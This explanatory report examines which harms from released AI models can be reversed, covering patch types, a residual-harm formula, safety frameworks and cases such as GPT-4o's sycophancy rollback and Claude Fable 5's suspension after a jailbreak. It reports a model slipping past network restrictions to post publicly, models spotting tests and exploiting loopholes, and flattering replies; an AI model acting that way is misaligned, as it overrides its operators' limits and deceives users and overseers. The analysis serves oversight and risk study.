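# Which harms from released AI models can be undone and which cannot

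## What release, patching and undoing mean

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can hold a conversation, write code, make images or carry out longer tasks at a user's request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta train these models and then release them for people outside the company to use. A released model can do harm by, for example, giving a user dangerous instructions, producing a fake photograph of a real person, or giving bad advice to somebody in a crisis. If it works as an agent, acting through tools such as a web browser or a command line, it may also delete files that nobody wanted deleted.

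Developers respond to harm by changing the model or taking it offline, and how much this helps depends heavily on the kind of harm. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the company may be able to stop it from doing so within a day, but the fix won't help someone who has already taken the dose.

A model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of its network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a set of files, which anyone who has them can copy. Whether a model's harms can be undone therefore depends largely on who holds those files.

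Bengio and colleagues also distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Such a system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A developer can often fix a fault in the system without changing the model.

### How a model reaches its users

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own app or website, where a person types and the company's servers generate the replies. Developers also sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. A shop's customer-service chatbot may well run on a model whose inner workings the shop has never seen. Some customers use the same model through a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power and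 also offers access to the model. A developer can also publish the model's weights for people to download.

One model can be released by several of these routes at once. OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow within days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud service, AWS, as another route. OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, so "released" meant different things for different customers.

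Astra is a closed model. It runs only on servers that OpenAI or its licensed hosts control, and OpenAI can change or cut off access to it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Large models need expensive machines, though. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the Llama model on one's own hardware takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Small models derived from DeepSeek's work run on a personal computer. People who cannot afford the hardware can rent it or use a company that hosts the model.

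The routes differ sharply in what the developer can do after release. Solaiman and colleagues point out that whoever runs an API can monitor requests, limit how many a customer sends, block a user at any time and swap the model behind the API without notice. A developer can do the same with its own app. With a cloud host, the developer has to act through the host, which may add a delay, but the host still controls every server the model runs on.

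None of this applies to a copy on somebody else's machine. The copy stays the same until its owner changes it, and outsiders can monitor it poorly or not at all. Solaiman and colleagues count this stability as a benefit, and it is one for a hospital or research group that needs the same results next year. But it also means that no fix reaches the copy unless the owner installs it. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can add a filter on its own servers or turn a customer away, but the customer can then download the weights and run them elsewhere.

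However a developer releases a model, the text, code and images it produces end up on users' devices and wherever users send them. Controlling the servers does not give the developer control over those copies.

### What counts as a patch

In this report, a patch is any change someone makes after release to stop a harm. Patches vary greatly in depth.

| Patch | What the developer does | What stays as it was |
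|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Rewrites the standing text that the model receives before each conversation | The weights, and with them the ability to do the harmful thing |
| New classifier | Adds a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them | The main model behind the screen |
| Retrained weights | Trains the model further so that it behaves differently | Any copy of the old weights that someone else holds |
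| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back in place of the released one | The earlier version's own faults |
| Suspension | Cuts access for a time, for everyone or for some users or features | The model, ready to return |
| Retirement | Stops offering the model for good | Whatever users have already taken from it |

New instructions are the quickest of these because they require no training. They are also fairly easy to defeat with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to help with requests its safeguards are meant to block. Retraining changes the model itself and takes longer, but it costs far less than building the model did. Bengio and colleagues describe developers updating a model through repeated rounds of further training, without repeating the first stage.

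Real repairs tend to combine several kinds of fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built to work unattended for very long stretches. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, whereas earlier controls had checked each action separately. It also gave users more ways to see and stop what the model was doing. Then it restored access, again on a limited scale.

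OpenAI could do all this because it held the only copies. The developer of an open-weight model can make the same repairs to the version on its own servers and publish the corrected weights. People who already have the old files may switch to the new ones, but anyone who wanted the fault has a reason to keep the old ones.

### Four things "undoing" can mean

People use the word "undo" loosely, and a developer who announces a fix has usually done only one of four quite different things.

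Stopping further harm leaves the harm already done in place, just as shutting off the water to a burst pipe leaves the carpet wet.

Recalling something that has spread is harder. A food company that finds glass in its jam asks shops and customers to send the jars back. The number it recovers depends on how well it can trace them, and it can't recover jam that people have already eaten.

Restoring what was damaged means putting it back as it was. For example, someone who deletes a folder of photographs by mistake can restore it from a backup, but only if they made one beforehand.

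When a loss cannot be restored, only compensation remains. A photo lab that ruins the only film of a wedding can refund the couple, or pay them much more than the film cost. The couple may feel fairly treated, but they still have no pictures, so paying for a loss does not count as restoring it.

Every patch in the table above is a way to stop further harm. Recall, restoration and compensation take further work, often by parties outside the company, such as the website that hosts a copied image, the administrator who keeps the backups, a court or an insurer. Which of these four responses is possible for a given harm depends on facts that a reviewer can partly check in advance, such as whether copies exist and whether anybody can find them.

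A harmless episode from OpenAI's work with its long-running model shows that taking something down, even quickly, may not recall it. OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model found a way past the restrictions on its network access and also posted them on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The post gave contestants a useful trick, but if it had contained something dangerous, closing it would have been too late to keep others from learning it.

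### The case for fixing faults after release

Developers release models knowing that some faults remain, and they have a serious argument for doing so. The general argument, patch-later reasoning, is that it is acceptable to release a model with known or unknown faults because its developer can find and fix them while the model is in use. OpenAI has set out this argument most fully, under the name "iterative deployment".

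The argument starts from the limits of testing. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI reported more than six months of safety work on GPT-4 between the end of training and public release, but conceded that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Users think of good and bad uses for a model that no tester thought of. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In the trial of the long-running model, for example, the model's failures appeared only once people had put it to work.

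In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of its strategy, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to see what the technology does, adjust the economy to it and write rules. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) It is hard to regulate something well when no one has used it. OpenAI later wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that it had "long felt" that society finds ways to evolve along with the technology. That is more an impression than a measurement, and it doesn't show how fast schools, courts or software maintainers adapt.

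The third strand concerns the consequences of mistakes. OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker systems early to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". *How we think about safety and alignment* ties this to a view of how AI progresses. If AGI arrived as a sudden jump, experience with today's models would teach developers little about it, and the sensible course would be to treat those models with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, the next system will resemble the present one, and developers can fix the faults that users expose now before those faults matter more. On this view, a long wait is also dangerous, because a company that kept every model in the laboratory would have no practice at repairing models in public use when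 it finally released a far more powerful one.

OpenAI could learn such a lesson from the long-running model with little harm because only its own staff were using the model and the company was monitoring their use. The episode is much better evidence for limited, monitored use than for release to millions of people.

All three strands hold only if the harms that occur before the fix are small or somebody can repair them. A chatbot that is rude to ten thousand people before its developer corrects it does little harm, and the developer learns from the mistake. But if a model gives one person a working method for making a weapon, the harm is whatever that person does with it, and a later patch can neither prevent nor repair that.

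A fix also has to reach the copies people are using. In 2023 OpenAI defended offering its most capable models through its own services and an API, saying this let it watch for misuse and keep adding safeguards. A closed model goes unfixed only until its developer acts, but an open-weight model remains a risk for as long as people keep using the old copies. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes some allowance for this by saying that a decision to share the weights of increasingly capable models should take account of how a malicious party could modify them.

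OpenAI has never claimed that the premise will hold for ever. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote about people working out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low", and said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. It later named some alternatives to general release: testing in secure settings, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools that an AI system has developed while withholding the system itself. By 2026 it was using some of them. It staged the release of Astra and withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the successor "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a safety review that a model must pass before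 each new stage of use, and accepts that such requirements slow its releases.

Former employees have criticised this reasoning. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to where *How we think about safety and alignment* placed the burden of proof. He read it as favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned, wrote in an October 2026 essay that "the time for trial and error is over" and called for safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

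## How to tell whether a harm can be undone

Whether a developer can afford trial and error depends on how much harm an error does and how much of that harm anyone can reverse. Five questions get a reviewer most of the way to an answer:

1. How long until somebody notices the harm?
2. How long after that until a fix is live?
3. Does the fix reach every copy of the model?
4. What share of the damage can somebody put back as it was?
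5. Does the harm come as many small events or as one large one?

The time taken to notice a fault should be counted from the model's release, which may be long before the first complaint. A company will probably hear within hours if its chatbot swears at customers, but if the chatbot gives one group of loan applicants slightly worse advice than another, the fault may last for a year because each applicant sees only their own answer. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's guide to complying with its AI law, asks developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. It also warns that the details that explain an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of it. A company that starts keeping records only after the first complaint may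 never find out how long the fault lasted.

How soon a harm is fixed depends partly on who is monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors for models in training and testing. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI has since built a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

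Those times apply to research work inside OpenAI, where monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing power needed for whatever it covers. They also cover only stopping a model, which is quicker than repairing it. A fix to a public product takes effect only once customers' requests go to the corrected version, including requests that pass through a cloud host.

When a reviewer asks whether the fix reaches every copy, the share of harmful use it misses matters more than the share of copies it misses, and the two can differ a lot. Ten criminals writing malware with an outdated model may do far more damage than a thousand hobbyists writing poems with it. The criminals are also the least likely to update, so a fix that reaches half of all copies may stop much less than half of the harmful use.

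The restorable share runs from 0 for a death to 1 for a deleted file with a perfect backup. It can shrink before anyone discovers the harm. If a firm keeps backups for 30 days and discovers on day 40 that an AI agent deleted its customer records, it can no longer recover them, though it could have ten days earlier. Slow detection therefore lets the harm continue and makes the existing harm harder to repair.

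A developer who notices the first ten cases of a fraud can prevent thousands more, and several common safeguards rely on this kind of early warning from small harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers the company prepares for before release, accepts as one possible safeguard that monitors catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". This is a reasonable plan against someone who needs weeks to defraud thousands of people, but it is much weaker against someone who needs the model's help only once.

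### Putting the answers into a formula

The formula below combines these answers. It was made for this report and is not an established measure. It is mainly useful for seeing which answer matters most.

Residual harm = (1 − s) × r × [d + k × (T − d)]

Residual harm is the harm that remains after the best available fix. The letters stand for:

- r, the harm per day, in any unit that suits the case, such as hijacked accounts or fake images
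- d, the number of days from release to a live fix, which includes the time it takes to notice the harm
- T, the number of days counted
- k, the share out of reach, meaning the part of the harmful use that continues after the fix because it runs on copies the developer does not control
- s, the restorable share, meaning the part of the harm already done that somebody can put back as it was

The term in square brackets is the number of days of harm. Each day before the fix counts in full, and each of the T − d days after it counts as a fraction k of a day. Multiplying by r converts days into harm, and multiplying by 1 − s removes the share of that harm that somebody can restore.

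Suppose a model does 10 units of harm a day, the fix goes live on day 14, half the damage can be undone, and the reviewer counts harm over one year. If the developer controls every copy, k is 0 and the residual harm is 0.5 × 10 × 14 = 70 units. If nine-tenths of the harmful use runs on other people's copies, k is 0.9 and the residual harm is 0.5 × 10 × (14 + 0.9 × 351), or about 1,650 units.

| Response | Residual harm if k = 0 | Residual harm if k = 0.9 |
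|---|---|---|
| No fix all year | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| Fix after 14 days | 70 | about 1,650 |
| Fix after 7 days | 35 | about 1,646 |
| Fix after 14 days, with three-quarters of the damage restorable | 35 | about 825 |

Releasing a patch in half the time halves the harm from a closed model but barely changes the harm from a model that has spread. Each day saved prevents (1 − s) × r × (1 − k) units of harm, which is 5 for the closed model and 0.5 for the one that has spread. Better restoration helps equally in both cases. A company that has published its weights may therefore do more good by paying for better backups or faster removal of fake images than by working on the patch.

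A small leak already makes a large difference. With only a tenth of harmful use out of reach, the 70 units become about 246.

The choice of T also matters unless k is 0, in which case harm stops with the fix. When k is 0.9, each further year adds more than 1,600 units, so anyone who quotes a single figure for an open-weight model should say how many years it covers. That figure may still be too low, because the formula applies the same s to all the harm, and damage from copies that nobody monitors is probably harder to trace and therefore to repair.

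### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harm arrives at a steady, visible rate, which is not true of a single catastrophe. An average of 10 units a day could mean ten small frauds every day, or a 1 per cent chance, over the year, of one disaster that causes 365,000 units of harm. With a fix on day 14, the formula gives 70 units for both, but the disaster will most likely cause no harm at all, and if it does happen it will cause far more than 70 units. It may also be the first sign that the model had a fault, in which case no one would have fixed the model on day 14. For this kind of harm, a reviewer has to ask how likely and how large the event is, and whether anything will prevent it before release.

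If nobody detects a harm, nobody fixes it, so the true figure in the example is the full 1,825. But the reviewer doesn't know r either. A developer with no complaints on file may well enter zero for r and get a result of zero, so the formula will look most reassuring when the developer knows least. It is better to write "unknown" and find out who would notice the harm.

Then there are rates that grow. Say the harm is 10 units a day in the first week and doubles every week after that, as it might when a jailbreak spreads through online forums. With half the damage restorable and every copy within reach, a fix after two weeks leaves 105 units, and a fix after one week leaves 35. Halving the delay now removes two-thirds of the harm, and a delay of four weeks leaves 525 units. Speed is worth more here than the steady-rate formula suggests. (Rates can also fall, for example when users move to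 a newer model, and then the formula overstates the later harm.)

The formula would fail in several of these ways at once for one danger that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI fears that AI systems that improve AI research could bring a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". It calls this risk potentially irremediable, and nobody could put a useful daily rate on it.

### What official texts say about irreversibility

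OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangerous abilities it will test for and guard against most closely. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* requires a risk to meet all of them:

- Plausible: somebody can trace a causal path from advanced AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
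- Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people either feel the severe harm at once or cannot escape it, because no workable remedy exists.

The last criterion covers harms that are either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm is instantaneous when nobody has time to step in, even if they can repair the damage afterwards, as with a power grid that fails and comes back a week later. It is irremediable when no feasible repair exists, however slowly the harm arrives. This is a sensible way to sort harms because it excludes only slow ones that people can remedy, and patch-later reasoning works best for those.

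OpenAI's other criteria exclude many irreversible harms. A single death is irreversible but falls far below the company's threshold for severity, although the company says its wider safety work also covers lesser harms. A risk must also be measurable, so a lasting harm that nobody can test for doesn't qualify.

The criteria leave out persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It addresses them through its usage rules and by investigating influence operations. But if a model slightly shifts the opinions of millions of people over several years, the harm does not look severe on any single day and is not easy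 to count. It may still be hard to undo, because people have no saved copy of their earlier beliefs to restore.

The EU's Code treats manipulation differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: "harmful manipulation", weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

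Samwald and colleagues treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. They call a risk "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it creates permanent changes, or lasting ones that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". This suits most real damage better than a plain yes or no. A hospital that spends a year rebuilding its records after an attack has remedied the harm in some sense, but not easily.

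The Code treats irreversibility as only a "contributing" characteristic of a systemic risk, the kind of large-scale risk the chapter covers. The essential characteristics are that the risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Irreversibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm to qualify. Other contributing characteristics resemble the questions above: harm that outpaces the response, harm that sets off further harm, and harm in which a few people or events do disproportionate damage.

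The systemic-risk rules apply to few companies. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints a statement in which the people who led the drafting said they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. A small image generator could permanently damage someone's reputation and still fall well outside the rules.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Companies have two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines don't follow irreversibility alone, since death is irreversible but doesn't have the shortest deadline. They may instead reflect how much a quick response can still save, which would be sensible, but the Code doesn't explain them. Each deadline runs from the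 day the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that takes a year to learn of it can still report on time.

Under the Code, a company can report an incident as "resolved" once it has taken steps to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. The harm to victims may therefore remain unrepaired after an incident is resolved. The Code also defines "post-market monitoring" as ending when the company retires the model from the market. People may keep using copies of published weights for years after that, so the harm that the formula counts under k can continue after monitoring has stopped.

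OpenAI's wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI still judged its flagship model by the existing framework.

### The questions applied to the main harms

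The answers below describe the typical case, and a particular incident can differ a good deal from its row. For several of these harms, the answer depends on backups, logs or cooperation from other companies.

| Harm | How soon does somebody notice? | How soon is a fix live? | Does the fix reach every copy? | What share is restorable? | Many small events or one large one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
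| Faulty behaviour of a closed model | Soon if users complain, late if the fault is subtle | Soon, by patch or rollback | Yes | Varies with what users did with the answers | Mostly small |
| Misuse of published weights | Often late, because nobody monitors private copies | Soon for new downloads | No | Varies with the misuse, but nobody can recall all the files | Either |
| Copying a model by training another on its outputs | Late if the copier spreads requests over many accounts | Soon for the accounts the developer finds | No, the student model belongs to someone else | Little or none of the copied ability | Many small requests that add up to one lasting loss |
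| Hazardous information a model has given out | Perhaps only when somebody uses it | Soon for a closed model | Not the answers people have saved | None of the knowledge | Possibly one very large event |
| Damage done by an AI agent | Soon with good logs, otherwise late | Soon, by cutting the agent's access | Yes for a closed model | High for files with backups, none for secrets that have leaked | Mostly small, large if the agent can reach critical systems |
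| Harmful generated content that has spread | Often when the victim finds it | Soon for new content | Not the copies on other sites and devices | Low, since viewers have already seen it | Many small events that can pile up on one person |
| Deaths and psychological injuries linked to chatbots | Often late, through families, doctors or courts | Varies, because the fault may show only over long conversations | Yes for a closed model | None for a death, uncertain for an injury | Separate cases, each potentially final for one person |
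| Weaker safety norms and a faster race between developers | Late, and people may disagree about whether it happened | No patch exists | Does not apply | Uncertain, and it depends on rivals and governments | One slow change made up of many decisions |

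## Withdrawing or rolling back a closed model

Faulty behaviour in a closed model is the easiest of these harms to stop, but the developer must decide how much to switch off. Most options take something away from users who did nothing wrong.

| Step | Time in a recent case | What it stops | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours, for GPT-4o in April 2025 | Some of the faulty behaviour | Usually little |
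| Rollback | About 24 hours, for GPT-4o in April 2025 | Faults that came in with the update | The update's improvements |
| New classifier | 18 days or less, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Most requests of one known harmful kind | Harmless requests that look similar |
| Suspension | Hours, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | All use of the model | Every product and routine that relies on it |
| Retirement | 15 days from notice to removal, for GPT-4o in 2026 | All use of the model, for good | The same, with no return date |
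| Deletion | Often years after the harm, because an investigation comes first | Any later return of the model | The model, and the money spent on training it |

Withdrawing a closed model can be faster than restoring it, because a developer can cut access without understanding the fault. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours, but needed more than two weeks to change the safeguards and get permission to bring the model back.

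### Rolling back the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. Late that night they rewrote the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

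The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode lasted about five days, and more than three of them passed before OpenAI acted. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Halving the 24-hour rollback would have shortened the episode by twelve hours, while a test that caught the fault before launch would have prevented it.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The update made several changes, including adding a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of replies that agree with them. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

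OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But their approval was poor evidence because people enjoy flattery, and the trial measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, released the new version based on the favourable results, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

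OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to treat personality faults, deception and made-up facts as grounds for blocking a launch even when it can't measure them precisely. It also planned a trial stage for volunteers and said it would announce small updates. It hadn't announced this update, so a user who asked ChatGPT for advice that weekend had no way of knowing the model had just changed.

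The rollback also removed whatever the update had improved, such as the model's use of memory and more recent data, and it restored an older version that had its own faults. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI didn't say which versions it meant, but families have blamed the model for deaths and injuries outside those five days in April.

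### Suspending Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

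After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic received the order, which took effect immediately, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed online.

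Anthropic complied but denied that the suspension made anyone much safer. It says that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. If that is right, Fable 5's marginal risk, meaning the risk it added to what existing models and tools already made possible, was close to zero for the examples in Amazon's report. But this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and it doesn't rule out that somebody could have taken the method further.

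Officials thought the danger was greater. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger version's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic denies. An unnamed senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The government didn't publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders couldn't settle the dispute.

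The suspension also took the model away from people who were using it to protect systems. Bracy quotes an open letter from nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts that described Anthropic's models as "quite good at finding flaws" but "not uniquely good". They argued that the order had deprived defenders of the best tools without any real risk to justify it. The letter supports Anthropic's general point about other models but is weaker evidence about what this jailbreak could do.

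The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software to look for every tool that might call the model, including tools that did so indirectly or switched automatically to the newest version. Moving to another model could mean rechecking contracts, data rules and test results. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

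Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore it to a select group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, after three days on sale and 19 days offline. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

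By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, tells the user when it has blocked a request, and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks others. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

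Even a 1 per cent failure rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a long run of them may attract attention. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

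Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate, so nobody outside the company can weigh the 99 per cent against these false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. The new classifier was for cybersecurity, so it may not explain the biology refusals.

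Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. The proposal doesn't specify a score at which a developer should suspend a model, which was the point in dispute in June.

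### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison wrote at the time that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, and that old conversations continued with the nearest GPT-5 version. GPT-4o was still available through the API, so the change mainly affected people who used the app. On 8 August, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

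OpenAI could reverse its decision within days because it still had the weights. A developer can bring back a retired closed model as long as it keeps the weights and is willing to pay for the computers to run them.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a narrower measure that OpenAI confirmed in September. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. A developer can use this kind of switching to withdraw a model from its riskiest use and keep it available for the rest, although users don't get the model they chose in those conversations.

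On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers and most people use ChatGPT free of charge. Even 0.1 per cent of the 700 million weekly users that Willison reported for August 2025 would be 700,000 people. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

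Some software also lost a model it depended on. A company that uses an API can often request a snapshot, a fixed and dated copy of a model whose behavior should stay the same. But OpenAI offered the later ChatGPT version of GPT-4o only as chatgpt-4o-latest, a label it reassigned with each update, and removed it on 17 February 2026. Wu found that the most recent fixed snapshot dates from November 2024. Anyone who had tuned a product to the later version had to return to that snapshot or start again with a newer model.

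For many users the loss was more personal. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. In about 13 per cent, users described relying on GPT-4o for work, and one creative professional called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". In about 27 per cent, users expressed attachment to it as a companion. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to the end of March 2026 and sorted them with a small language model. About 22,900 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o, which was trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship in 37 per cent of them and the lack of an adequate replacement in 28 per cent.

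People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. Both studies are good evidence that some people felt a serious loss, but they can't show how many did or whether it made anyone ill. The reaction fits earlier research that Lai summarises, in which some users of the companion app Soulmate grieved its shutdown as though someone had died.

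Retiring a model can therefore also cause harm, probably most to people who depended heavily on it. These may be the same people the model was hurting. OpenAI counted reduced emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Someone who relies on a chatbot through a crisis could be endangered both by its answers and by its sudden removal.

A long notice period makes a model's withdrawal easier for its users but leaves people exposed to its faults for longer. Long notice is easy to justify when the model's main fault is its age. If the model is encouraging people to harm themselves, the developer may have to cut access at once and find another way to support the users who lose it.

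### Orders to withdraw or delete a model

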